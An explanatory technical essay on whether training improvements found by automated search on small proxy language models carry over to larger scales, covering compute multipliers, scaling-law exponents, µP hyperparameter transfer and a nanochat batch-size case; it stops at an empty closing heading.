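# Do improvements found by automated search on small models survive scaling?

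## Proxy models and what it means for a gain to survive scaling

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Training adjusts its parameters, which are billions of numbers, as the network predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens. Before training starts, the developers have to choose the architecture (how the network's layers connect), the optimizer (the rule that turns prediction errors into parameter updates), and the rest of the training recipe, such as the learning rate, batch size and mix of data. The direct way to judge a change to any of these is to train the full model with and without it, but hardly anyone can afford that. Researchers instead try the change on a proxy model, a small model that is cheap to train and stands in for the large one. They hope that a change that helps the proxy will also help at the target scale,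 the model size and training length at which they intend to use it.

Automated search depends much more than manual search on the hope that gains on a proxy model will carry over to the target scale. A person might test a dozen ideas in a month, while a program, now often a language model that edits training code by itself, can test hundreds in a weekend and keep the ones that score best. Some of those will be scale-general gains, which keep helping up to the target scale, and others will be scale-specific tricks, which help the proxy model but fade or do harm at larger scales. Both kinds can have identical scores on the proxy model.

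### Why researchers use proxy models

In *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) treat whether a gain survives scaling as a question of cause and effect. A developer wants to know the difference in average outcome between a recipe with the change and the same recipe without it, at the target scale. A proxy experiment makes this comparison on a smaller model, using orders of magnitude less compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) that training takes. Because the experimenter controls both runs, the measured difference is an effect of the change, and enough repeats make the estimate precise. König and colleagues stress that proxy runs alone cannot establish whether the large model would show the same effect, and that this requires further experiments at a larger scale.

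People accept the risk because training runs take so much compute. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of methods for extrapolating from small runs to large ones, trained language models of 16 million to 1 billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards. One hundred of these runs take about 3,500 hours on an A100 graphics processor. A search that tried 700 changes, with one such run for each, would need about 25,000 hours.

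Proxy models have a good record of predicting how the loss of a single recipe falls as model and data grow. König and colleagues cite a 67-billion-parameter model whose performance its developers predicted accurately from models that used a thousandth of the compute. Their record is worse when recipes differ. Several groups found that their formulas for predicting loss held only while the mix of training data stayed the same, and another found that proxy models became unreliable for choosing training data once other training settings changed. An automated search works by comparing recipes, so successes with a single recipe are weak evidence that proxy models can guide one reliably.

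### What differs between a proxy and its target

A small model differs from a large one in several ways, and the effect of a change can depend on any of them. The most visible differences are width, the number of values each layer uses to represent a token, and depth, the number of layers. Both affect the size of the signals inside the network. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), an essay by a practitioner, points out that in random networks their overall size grows with the square root of the width. In the usual transformer, the standard architecture of language models, each block of layers adds its output to a running sum. The sum grows with depth, so later blocks contribute a smaller and smaller share of it.

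In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) tested a small operation that rescales this running sum and adds the output of the early layers back in. The standard transformer needed 1.12 times the compute to match it at 10^18 FLOPs, and 1.25 times at 10^20 FLOPs. They hypothesize that the operation makes use of blocks that would otherwise do little, and that larger models have proportionally more such blocks. If so, a test on a shallow proxy model understates the benefit.

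A proxy model also trains on fewer tokens. Some proxies keep the full parameter count and only shorten the training. The ratio of tokens to parameters often matters more than the total number of tokens. The compute-optimal ratio, which gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute, is usually about 20, but it depends on the setup. Chen and colleagues settled on 5 for their standard transformer and 7 to 8 for variants that add layers in the middle of training. Using the same ratio for every architecture therefore puts some of them at a disadvantage.

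Batch size, the amount of text between two parameter updates, can mislead because a short run has time for few updates. A change that fits in more of them may win for that reason alone, an advantage that would not carry over to a long run. Context length, the amount of text the model can draw on for one prediction, affects how much compute is needed for attention, the part of a transformer that compares tokens with one another. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) analyses NESTOR, an architecture that uses fewer FLOPs for attention, and derives that its advantage grows with context length. A proxy with a short context would hide part of that advantage.

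A small run rarely uses up the supply of good text, but a large one may have to repeat it, and this can reverse a conclusion drawn from the small run. Chen and colleagues studied looping, in which the model's internal representation of the text passes through the same layers several times. On fresh text, the best number of passes was between one and two at every compute budget. When they trained for ten rounds on the same 100 million tokens, the best number rose from about one to about seven as compute grew.

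*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* adds two mechanisms, drawn from experience, by which a change that works in a small model can fail in a large one. Its author describes much of the essay as tacit knowledge, so these are plausible explanations more than measured results. First, a small model lacks the capacity to learn the full structure of its data, so a hand-built assumption about that structure helps it. A large model can learn the real structure, and the assumption, which is never quite right, hinders it. Second, the code may contain a bug, such as a faulty normalization step that leaks a trace of the next token to the model. A small model may be unable to exploit so faint a signal, but a large one learns to use it, and the run collapses with no obvious cause.

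### The score and the search loop

The usual score for a proxy run is validation loss. The experimenter sets some text aside before training and averages −ln p over its tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower is better. A variant, bits per byte, converts the loss to bits and divides by the number of bytes instead of tokens, so that models that split text into tokens differently can be compared. A loss of 3.0 per token, on text with 4.5 bytes per token, is 3.0 / (ln 2 × 4.5) ≈ 0.96 bits per byte.

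Scores on mathematics or coding tests are closer to what developers care about, but they are poor signals at this size because some abilities appear only in larger models. *ScAn-Bench* uses validation loss because it falls steadily with compute and suits curve fitting. However, a model's loss can fall as it gets better at predicting web text, even if it barely improves at the rare skills its developers want.

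The search repeats four steps: propose a change, train with it, score the result, and keep the change if the score improved. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes the version now in wide use as a frozen dataset, a frozen metric and one editable file. Under the task instructions in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), for example, the searcher must minimize validation bits per byte in five-minute training runs. It may rewrite anything in the training script, including the architecture, optimizer, batch size and model size, but it may not change the data, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), the evaluation code or the time limit. A run that crashes counts as a failure unless the bug is obvious and quick to fix.

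Three kinds of automated search can propose changes. Hyperparameter search varies numbers that a person has listed in advance, such as the learning rate, either at random or by using a statistical model to pick promising values. Evolutionary search and neural architecture search assemble whole designs from a set of parts, for instance by mutating the best designs so far. In agent search, a language model edits the training code, runs it, reads the score and keeps or discards the edit. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) applied agent search to recipes whose adjustable parts included data, schedules, losses, compression and systems code.

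Agent search became widely known in March 2026 through Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, whose agent ran 700 experiments in two days on a small language model. Kahn (2026) reported in *'The Karpathy Loop'* that critics said Karpathy had rediscovered part of AutoML, an older family of methods for automating machine learning. Karpathy replied that earlier architecture search was far weaker, because an agent writes arbitrary code and learns from its previous experiments. The edits are often modest. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) reproduces several from one search: a smoothing setting in the optimizer goes from 0.95 to 0.97, one normalization layer replaces another, and the context gets longer while each batch holds fewer sequences.

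That last edit shows how the search loop interacts with the gap between proxy and target. The search picks the batch size and model size that work best for five minutes of training on that particular processor. Faster code also counts as an improvement, because it fits more updates into the five minutes. Such a gain may be real, but it depends on the hardware and will carry over only if the large run has the same bottleneck.

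### How often small results mislead

Some researchers hold that tricks from small models often fail on large ones, and that picking the few that will work takes taste and expensive trials. Drawing on a literature review and tests on a 165-million-parameter model, Josephson (2025) made the related argument in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the largest past advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. A commenter on a forum copy of the essay objected that the three largest advances it discusses, including the transformer, were first found in experiments of around 10^19 FLOPs, or about an hour on one modern processor. The commenter cared more about whether small experiments can predict a gain at large scale, even if the gain is small or absent on the small model. Josephson's measurements cannot settle this because they all come from one model size.

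Others point out that today's methods usually beat older ones at every size, including in the small runs typical of the past. The historical record includes both patterns. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that transformers' advantage over older networks grew with compute, but that refinements made after 2017 changed scaling little.

The two camps are partly talking about different sets of methods. Today's standard methods were selected through years of trials at increasing scale, so they would be expected to work at many sizes. Improvements just found by a search on one proxy model have not been tested this way, and their failure rate could be high even if nearly everything in current use is robust.

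### Four meanings of "survives"

People also disagree partly because "survived scaling" can mean any of four things, which do not imply one another.

The weakest claim is that the gain keeps its sign, meaning the change still helps at the target scale, even if only slightly. Even this sometimes fails. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites work on data filtering (removing low-quality text before training) which found that filtering helps when compute is small, helps less as compute grows, and should be dropped entirely when compute is large enough.

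A stronger claim is that the gain stays the same size at every scale. Forethought notes that if a developer knew this in advance, a test at one scale would be enough. Whether the claim is true can depend on whether the gain is measured in compute or in loss. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* shows that, under its assumptions, an architecture can save the same fraction of compute at every scale while the difference in loss shrinks toward zero.

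A search that chooses among many candidates needs their ranking to hold at the target scale. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) frames the problem this way, as finding a small-model score that correlates well with the large model's score, for example from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. The ranking can change even when every change that helps the small model also helps the large one. Suppose one change is equivalent to 1.5 times the compute on the proxy model and 1.1 times on the target model, while a rival is equivalent to 1.3 times on both. Both gains survive, but the search picks the first change when the rival is better at the target scale. A high correlation can also make a search look more reliable than it is. The correlation may come mostly from candidates that are bad at every scale, while the order among the top few, which is all that matters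 for the choice, is close to random.

Finally, the best settings may hold, so that the learning rate or weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters toward zero) that suited the proxy model also suits the target. *σTransfer* (2026) gives a clear example from uncertainty estimation, using a setting that controls how strongly a prior constrains the estimates. Under the standard way of setting up networks, the best value of this setting shifted by a factor of about 1.6 with each doubling of width and never levelled off, so no proxy was wide enough to be reliable. Under rules designed for transfer, the best value converged, and the average increase in loss from using the proxy's best value on the target fell from 0.013 to 0.0014.

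Settings that fail to carry over can make a good change look bad. When Chen and colleagues gave their modified transformer the standard transformer's settings, its loss was 0.0078 worse at a depth of eight blocks, and the growing advantage described above disappeared from the larger runs. Anyone who had run only that comparison would have concluded that the change works only at certain scales. A bad change can also look good if the search tuned the changed recipe but nobody retuned the unchanged baseline.

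### The compute multiplier

A loss difference is hard to interpret alone, since a difference of 0.02 might be trivial or might take months of extra processor time to match. Researchers therefore convert it into a compute multiplier, which is how many times more compute the baseline needs to reach the same loss as the changed recipe. Gundlach and colleagues call this "compute-equivalent gain", *SNOO* (2025) uses "compute factor", and optimizer papers mostly use "speedup".

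The conversion rests on a scaling law, a fitted formula for how loss falls as parameters, data or compute grow. Chen and colleagues write the loss at compute C as a constant floor plus a term that shrinks as a power of C. The floor is the part of the error that no amount of compute removes, because text is partly unpredictable. What remains above it is the reducible loss:

r(C) = a·C^(-b)

The coefficient a is the reducible loss at C = 1, and the exponent b sets how steeply the loss falls. Let the baseline have a₀ and b₀, let the variant have a₁ and b₁, and assume that both share the same floor. If the variant trains with compute C, the baseline needs m·C to match it, where

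a₀·(m·C)^(-b₀) = a₁·C^(-b₁)

Taking logarithms and solving for m gives

ln m = (1/b₀)·ln(a₀/a₁) + (b₁/b₀ − 1)·ln C

If the change affects only the coefficient, then b₁ = b₀, the last term vanishes, and the multiplier is the same at every scale. The multiplier grows with compute if the change raises the exponent, but shrinks and eventually falls below 1 if the change lowers it. *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) gives the extreme case of a variant with the same coefficient as the baseline and twice the exponent, where the baseline needs the square of the variant's compute to match it.

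Take a worked example, with the proxy's compute as the unit. The baseline has a = 1 and b = 0.05. The variant has a = 0.98 and b = 0.045, so it starts lower and falls less steeply. Then

ln m = 0.404 − 0.1·ln C

On the proxy model, where ln C = 0, the variant matches a baseline trained with e^0.404 = 1.5 times the compute, which is an excellent result. At 8 times the proxy's compute, this multiplier falls to 1.22, and at about 57 times the two recipes tie. Beyond that, the variant is worse than the baseline. At 1,000 times the proxy's compute, the baseline reaches the same loss with a quarter less compute. Other variants with the same score on the proxy model can scale quite differently, as the multipliers below show.

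| Compute relative to the proxy | Variant with b = 0.045 | Variant with b = 0.050 | Variant with b = 0.055 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 8 | 1.22 | 1.50 | 1.84 |
| 57 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 2.99 |

A search that scores only at C = 1 has no information about which column a winner belongs to.

Measured shifts in the exponent range from slight to large. *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* reports an exponent for training compute 1.39 times that of its baseline. The variants that Chen and colleagues trained changed the exponent far less. One, a transformer with more layers for its width, had a flat multiplier of about 1.08. Another, which adds layers partway through training, had a multiplier that rose from 1.30 at 10^18 FLOPs to 1.55 at 10^20. A further run at eight times the compute of the largest fitted runs had a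 loss slightly below the prediction. That rise in the multiplier over a hundredfold range of compute corresponds to an exponent only about 4 percent larger than the baseline's. If the exponent in the example were 4 percent smaller instead of 10 percent, the tie would come at about 24,000 times the proxy's compute instead of 57, which for many projects is beyond the target scale. The crossover point depends so strongly on the exponent that a rough estimate of b is of little use for predicting it.

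Theorists disagree about whether exponents change at all. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that generic mechanisms fix the exponents for current language models, and that architecture and data affect only the coefficients. If they are right, well-tuned gains should have multipliers that stay constant with scale, and a shrinking multiplier points to bad tuning or to a proxy too small to follow the law. Chen and colleagues tuned every architecture separately and still found different exponents, which is direct evidence against a strict version of the claim, though over a limited range. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) predicts from a simplified model that a better optimizer improves the exponent, but this prediction would have to be reconciled with published measurements in which the advantage shrinks as models grow.

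A single power law is also not always a good description. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fitted one optimizer's data and obtained an exponent of 0.044 without a floor and 0.065 with a floor of about 0.99. The choice of fit hardly matters for a comparison inside the measured range. At a total loss of 3, a gap of 0.06 converts to a multiplier of about 1.6 under either fit. The choice matters more for extrapolation. Starting from a loss of 3, the predicted loss after 100,000 times more compute is 1.81 without a floor and 1.94 with one. A curve with two regimes, steep at small scale (0.115) and shallow at large scale (0.032), also fitted the same data well.

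Small exponents make multipliers measured on proxy runs unreliable, because dividing by b₀ = 0.05 magnifies any error in the logarithm of the loss twentyfold. The multiplier of 1.5 in the example rests on a 2 percent difference in reducible loss, and a carelessly tuned baseline whose reducible loss is 1 percent too high inflates any variant's multiplier by a factor of 1.22. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* estimates that differences in how well studies tune AdamW, the standard optimizer, can shift a reported speedup by 0.2 to 0.3. Random variation between runs can also hide a gain's decline with scale. In a second pair of runs at 8 times the compute, the lead of the example's variant drops from 2 percent of the reducible loss to 1 percent. If each of the four runs varies by half a percent, the standard error of that drop is 1 percent, as large as the drop itself.

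## Carrying hyperparameters from a small model to a large one

Hyperparameters are numbers that developers set before training, such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters), weight decay and batch size. Their best values usually change as a model grows, so copying them from a proxy model can distort the compute multiplier at the target scale.

Such an error can make a good change look bad, as it did for Chen and colleagues, or a bad one look good. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that the multipliers of three newer optimizers held near 1.4 as models grew if the settings were scaled correctly, but vanished if they were not. An established baseline may also have good scaling rules when the new method has none. *The Tamed Subgradient Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm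 beyond Convexity* (2026) describes a new optimizer that had the lowest validation bits per byte on a shallow model. The codebase's developers had calibrated its scaling rules for AdamW and Muon, another optimizer, so on a deeper model the rules automatically brought those two close to their best settings.

### Why the best learning rate depends on width

A very small network is enough to show the problem. It takes one number x as input, computes n hidden values h_i = u_i·x, and adds them up with weights v_i:

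f = v₁·h₁ + … + v_n·h_n

The width is n. Standard initialization draws each u_i at random with a typical size of 1 and each v_i with a standard deviation of 1/√n. The n terms of the sum have random signs and mostly cancel, so if each had size 1, the sum would be only about √n. The factor of 1/√n in v offsets this growth, so f starts out at the same size at every width.

Training ends the cancellation. Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW builds, divides each gradient by its own recent size, so in an early step every parameter moves by roughly the learning rate η, up or down. The gradient for v_i is proportional to h_i, which means that each v_i moves in step with the sign of its own h_i. All n terms now push the output the same way. With x = 1, the update to v changes the output by

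η·(|h₁| + … + |h_n|) ≈ 0.8·η·n

where 0.8 is the average absolute value of a standard normal number. This grows with n instead of √n.

The update to u moves each h_i by η at any width. These movements also line up, this time with the signs of v, so they change the output by about 0.8·η·n·s, where s is the standard deviation of v. Under standard initialization s = 1/√n, so this part of the change grows with √n.

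Maximal update parametrization (µP) removes both kinds of growth. According to Qiu and colleagues, it requires each update to change every layer's output by an amount that does not depend on width. In the small network, dividing the learning rate of v by n removes the first kind of growth, and starting v with a standard deviation of 1/n instead of 1/√n removes the second. The learning rate of u can stay as it is.

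Real networks also have n-by-n matrices between their hidden layers. Each value that such a matrix produces is a sum over n inputs, so the argument for v applies to its updates, and its Adam learning rate must fall as 1/n. Its initial standard deviation stays at 1/√n, because the next layer needs inputs of normal size from the start. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, derived the full set of rules for Adam:

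| Weights | Initial standard deviation: standard | Initial standard deviation: µP | Adam learning rate: standard | Adam learning rate: µP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input, including token embeddings | constant | constant | constant | constant |
| Hidden matrices | 1/√n | 1/√n | constant | 1/n |
| Output | 1/√n | 1/n | constant | 1/n |

For transformers, µP also changes how attention scores are scaled. Attention compares two vectors of length d by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. This sum is usually divided by √d, which is appropriate if the vectors are unrelated. Training makes them related, so µP divides by d instead.

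### From width 256 to width 4,096

Suppose a sweep at width 256 finds that a learning rate of 0.001 works best. One update to the output weights changes the output by about 0.8 × 0.001 × 256 ≈ 0.2. At width 4,096, the same learning rate changes it by about 3.3. If the output is the log-odds of a token, one update multiplies the odds by 1.2 at width 256 and by 26 at width 4,096.

µP keeps 0.001 for the embeddings and divides the rate by 16, to 0.0000625, for the hidden matrices and the output weights. The initial standard deviation falls from 0.0625 to 0.0156 in the hidden matrices and, if the output weights also start from 0.0625 at width 256, to 0.0039 there. One update to the output weights again changes the output by about 0.2.

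Dividing the whole model's learning rate by 16 would also stop the blow-up, but the embeddings would then learn 16 times too slowly. Yang and colleagues therefore expect a wide model under standard rules to do worse than a µP model, even with a carefully tuned single learning rate.

The same arithmetic can also create a false gain. Muon normalizes the update to each matrix as a whole, and for square matrices its µP learning rate does not depend on width. If a developer copies both optimizers' learning rates from width 256 to width 4,096, Muon's rate will be about right but AdamW's will be sixteen times too high. Muon's lead over AdamW will then appear to grow with scale, regardless of its real size.

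### The original tests of µP

Yang and colleagues first found that, in a small image classifier with standard rules, the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten between widths 256 and 8,192. Under µP, it did not shift. They then tuned a translation model with 4 million parameters and copied the settings to one with 40 million. With standard rules, training diverged, meaning that the loss grew uncontrollably. With µP, the copied settings reached a median score of 35.3 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality. Tuning the larger model directly with the same compute, enough for 5 trials instead of 64, reached 35.0.

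Their largest test used a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. The proxy had 40 million parameters and a width of 256, and the whole search used 7 percent as much compute as the final run. The large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings. However, the two runs differed in other ways. The rerun mistakenly used an older way of encoding word positions, and the µP model needed higher numerical precision to avoid diverging. The test is good evidence that settings can carry over to a model 168 times larger, but it does not show how much of the 0.05 difference came from them.

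The theory covered only width, but Yang and colleagues found that most settings also carried over to other depths, batch sizes and training lengths, provided that the proxy was at least about 256 wide and 4 layers deep and was trained for at least about 5,000 steps. A search that gives each candidate five minutes can easily fall below those minimums. The best initialization scale did not carry over well across depth, and the researchers expected weight decay not to carry over at all, because the right amount depends on the data as well as the model.

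### What µP leaves open

Later work has extended the rules to the other ways a target model differs from its proxy. The most complete set is in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues, 2025).

To carry hyperparameters over to a deeper model, the rule shrinks what each block adds to the transformer's running sum. If the target has m times as many layers as the proxy, the rule multiplies each block's output by m^(-α) and the hidden learning rates by a further m^(α-1), with α between 0.5 and 1. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that the best learning rate carried over at both α = 0.5 and α = 1. An earlier group had reported worse transfer at 0.5, but Mlodozeniec and colleagues could not reproduce that result and found a mistake in the group's rule for one of AdamW's constants. Small implementation errors may therefore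 explain some of the disagreements in this literature.

A rule of thumb for batch size is to multiply the learning rate by √κ when the batch becomes κ times larger. When batches are small, most of each update is noise, and the random movement that builds up over a run depends on the number of steps times the square of the learning rate. The larger batch means 1/κ as many steps on the same data, so the √κ factor keeps the random movement the same. Mlodozeniec and colleagues derived the same factor for weight decay, and in their tests neither the learning rate nor the weight decay carried over without it. But the rule is not universal. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) tested 216 combinations of fixed, square-root and linear scaling on language models and 648 on an image task. The best combination differed between the two tasks, and within each task it changed with the target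 batch size.

The evidence on training length is more scattered. At a fixed batch size, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that the best learning rate falls with the square root of the number of steps, so a run 16 times longer needs a quarter of the rate. Earlier fits they cite put the exponent between 0.3 and 0.7, which gives 0.44 to 0.14 of the rate for the same run. *Truncate or Not?* (2026) borrowed a rule with an exponent of 0.32 and found the exponent too small, since the best rate kept falling below the rule's prediction as the token budget grew. *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory* (2026) arrives at an exponent of 0.75 for developers who also retune momentum, which would mean an eighth of the rate.

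One way around the problem is to train on more tokens by enlarging the batch while keeping the number of steps fixed. In tests by Mlodozeniec and colleagues, the learning rate then carried over almost perfectly, though they expect this to fail once batches get too large. Hardware often determines the batch size anyway, so *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) fixes the batch at the size that keeps the processors busiest and transfers only the learning rate, first across model sizes and then, using a fitted law, across token counts.

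Learning-rate schedules, which set how the rate falls during training, require particular caution when a search uses short runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues compared 4,842 schedules at five training lengths and found that the best schedule for a short run was never the beginning of the best schedule for a longer one. Short runs do best when the rate drops early, but the same drop would slow down a long run.

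Weight decay is the least settled hyperparameter. In the usual version of AdamW, each step shrinks the parameters by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay, so a rule that divides the learning rate by 16 also divides the shrinkage by 16 unless the weight decay rises to compensate. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) lists three published rules for models trained with Muon and µP. They make weight decay inversely proportional to the number of tokens, to the square root of the product of tokens and parameters, or to width. For a model with twice the width, twice the depth and eight times the tokens, the first two rules give an eighth of the small model's weight decay and the third gives half. The paper also cites observations that larger models benefit from more weight decay, which none of the three rules predicts.

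In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) study the quantity B/(ηλD), where B is the batch size, η the learning rate, λ the weight decay and D the number of training tokens. It is roughly the fraction of the run over which the parameters average past updates. Its best value follows a power law in tokens per parameter. If every model in a series trains on the same number of tokens per parameter, the developer can hold this quantity constant, but a proxy trained on far fewer tokens per parameter than the target will give the wrong weight decay.

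Mlodozeniec and colleagues also ran an automated search on a model with 50 million parameters, looking for separate learning rates, weight decays and other settings for each type of layer. A model with the best single set of values for all layers had to train 2.3 times longer to match the result. Ordinary random search mostly failed, because training diverged abruptly when learning rates were too high, and that limit differed between layer types by orders of magnitude. They then used their rules to carry both sets of values to models with more than 400 times the compute, without further tuning. The layer-by-layer settings still trained faster, but the speedup fell to about 1.3 times. Mlodozeniec and colleagues do not know whether the rules carried the settings over imperfectly or whether large models gain less from tuning each layer type separately.

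### Small models are harder to tune

All these rules assume that the developer found the right settings on the proxy. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, show that this takes far more trials than most researchers run. They trained about 3,800 language models at seven sizes, doubling from 4 million to 268 million parameters. They ran between 826 and 934 trials at each of the four smallest sizes, 128 at each of the next two, and 64 at the largest. For each trial, they drew seven settings at random, including the learning rate (from 0.00001 to 0.1), weight decay, batch size and warmup length. They fitted a scaling law to the best results from the four smallest sizes and checked it on the larger ones.

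With 4 trials per model size, no scaling law was visible, and with 16 the law was too noisy to estimate. With 64 it was clear but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. Other choices that researchers argue over mattered less. Different ways of counting parameters hardly changed the result. Lowering the learning rate at the end of training made the law much more precise, but the law was recognizable without it.

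The reason is that good settings are rarer in small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best result, and at 134 million parameters 28.1 percent did. Four random trials on the larger model are therefore about as likely to include a good setting as sixteen on the smaller one. Part of this difference may arise because losses shrink as models grow, which makes a fixed tolerance easier to meet. The tolerance is also wide. At 4.5 characters per token, 0.1 bits per character is about 0.3 nats per token, many times larger than the differences a search is meant to detect.

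Lourie and colleagues also estimated how many independent combinations of settings matter near the optimum. This number fell as models grew, until it reached one. According to their analysis, the expected gap to the best possible loss shrinks as M^(-2/γ), where M is the number of trials and γ is the number of combinations that matter. Halving the gap takes four times as many trials when γ = 4, but only 1.4 times as many when γ = 1. They note that µP might change this pattern.

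Automated search usually gives each candidate one run with settings inherited from the previous winner. This is a problem on very small models, where the score depends heavily on how well those settings happen to suit the candidate. A slightly wrong setting does less harm on larger models, which helps when a candidate is promoted to one.

### How far a well-tuned law extrapolates

Even with careful tuning, predictions for much larger models were unreliable. The law fitted at 4 to 34 million parameters predicted losses well up to 268 million. Lourie and colleagues then refitted it on separate samples of 128 trials per size. The resulting curves agreed near the fitted sizes but diverged at larger ones, mainly because the samples gave very different estimates of the loss floor.

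By their formula for how errors spread, with four equally spaced sizes, a 1 percent error in the reducible loss at 34 million parameters becomes 1.6 percent at 268 million and 3.7 percent at 34 billion. This is the easier case, where the floor is known. Errors at the smallest and largest fitted sizes affect the prediction most, so thorough tuning matters most at those sizes.

Lourie and colleagues tested their method on where to place normalization layers in a transformer, a question that took the field almost three years to settle. These layers rescale a model's internal values to a standard size. The original transformer applied them after adding each block's output to the running sum (post-norm), while current models apply them to each block's input (pre-norm). For pre-norm, they ran 128 trials at each of 4, 34 and 134 million parameters. Post-norm proved harder to tune, so they ran 511,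 512 and 128 trials at those sizes. One run at a billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million or 1,024 at 34 million, so the whole experiment took about as much compute as 4.6 billion-parameter runs.

Pre-norm scaled better than post-norm over the range tested. It also became easier to tune as it grew, while many post-norm trials still got stuck at a worse loss at the largest size. At equal loss, the two designs scored about equally on simple question-answering tests, so comparing them by loss was fair.

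Extrapolation alone would have left the question open. When each design had its own floor, the fitted curves implied that post-norm would overtake pre-norm at some size beyond those tested. When both shared one floor, pre-norm stayed ahead. Lourie and colleagues favored pre-norm because it did better at the sizes tested and was easier to tune. That choice matches what the field has learned, but they knew the answer in advance. Someone comparing two new designs would have to choose between the fits without knowing the answer. Lourie and colleagues also limit the method to changes in the model, because equal loss no longer implies equal ability when the training data differ.

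### A batch size that was right at 12 layers

nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's open-source code for training small language models, provides a documented case of a setting that went out of date as the model grew. Its developers tune on a 12-layer model, and the number of layers determines the width and the other dimensions. nanochat's *Leaderboard* records how fast eight H100 processors can train a model that beats GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, on a set of 22 tests.

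In early February 2026 the record was 2.91 hours, for a 26-layer model with a batch of about 0.5 million tokens. Karpathy had tuned that batch size on the 12-layer model, but in experiments on the 26-layer model, 1 million tokens worked better. With the larger batch, training took 7,226 steps instead of 14,889 and used 3 percent fewer tokens, and the time to reach the same threshold fell 5 percent, to 2.76 hours. Validation loss was slightly worse, at 0.7465 bits per byte against 0.7450, while the test score rose from 0.258 to 0.260. That rise means little, because seven identical runs of a later version differed by up to 0.016 on the same score.

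Karpathy then replaced the fixed value with a rule that works out the batch size from depth. nanochat's *scaling laws* documentation gives it as

B = 524,288 × (D/D_ref)^0.383

rounded to the nearest power of two. D is the number of training tokens, which the code sets in proportion to parameters, and D_ref is its value for the 12-layer model. The exponent comes from *Power Lines*. The model page *d12 optimized 286m seed1* lists 110 million parameters of the kind that count here for 12 layers, and the leaderboard runs imply about 918 million for 26 layers. The ratio of 8.35 gives a batch 2.25 times the original, or 1.18 million tokens, which rounds to 1 million. At 16 layers, with 235 million parameters, the rule still rounds to 0.5 million. A test at that depth would not have exposed the problem.

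The batch size affects other settings too. nanochat multiplies learning rates by √(B/B_ref), where B_ref is the original batch of 524,288 tokens, and sets weight decay so that B/(ηλD) stays constant. For the 26-layer model, these rules raise the learning rates by a factor of 1.41 and lower the weight decay from 0.2 to about 0.034. According to the documentation, the square-root rule is only an assumption for Muon, which nanochat uses for most of its matrices.

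### What to carry over, what to retune and how to spot mistakes

The evidence supports treating different settings differently. A reasonable division for a ladder, meaning a series of model sizes that all train by the same rules, is as follows.

| Setting | Rule between rungs | Work on each rung |
|---|---|---|
| Initialization | µP scaling with width | None |
| Size of block outputs | Shrink with depth, α between 0.5 and 1 | None |
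| Learning rates of layer types relative to one another | µP scaling with width | None |
| Overall learning rate | Square root of batch size; falls with training length | Sweep one multiplier |
| Batch size | Grows with tokens, exponent near 0.38 | Try half and double |
| Weight decay | Hold B/(ηλD) constant at fixed tokens per parameter | Retune, above all if the ratio changes or data repeat |
| Learning-rate schedule | Keep the shape, stretched to the full run | Retune if runs get much longer |

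The smallest model needs the widest hyperparameter search, with hundreds of trials if it has only a few million parameters, and larger models need fewer. The baseline should be tuned as carefully as the changed recipe, but a recipe that is harder to tune needs more trials, as post-norm did.

Mistakes in carrying hyperparameters to a larger model often show up early in training. Yang and colleagues tracked how much a model's outputs and attention scores changed over the first four updates at several widths. These changes stay about the same size at every width under correct scaling, but grow with width under standard rules. A second check, which needs slightly longer runs, compares training loss across widths. Under µP with fixed settings, a wider model should have a lower training loss than a narrower one at every point in training, apart from noise. If the loss curves cross, the likely cause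 is a wrong scaling rule or a bug.

In the learning-rate sweeps, small shifts in the best multiplier from one model size to the next are normal and do little harm. But if the best multiplier moves in the same direction each time, the scaling rule has the wrong exponent, and the error will keep growing up to the target scale.

The hardest case to diagnose is a compute multiplier that shrinks as models grow, because the cause could be either poorly transferred hyperparameters or a change that only helps at certain scales. Retuning both recipes at the largest feasible model size distinguishes the two. If the multiplier recovers, the hyperparameters caused the decline. If it stays low after an equally thorough search for both recipes, the benefit of the change itself is probably fading with scale.

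## Comparing optimizers at several model sizes

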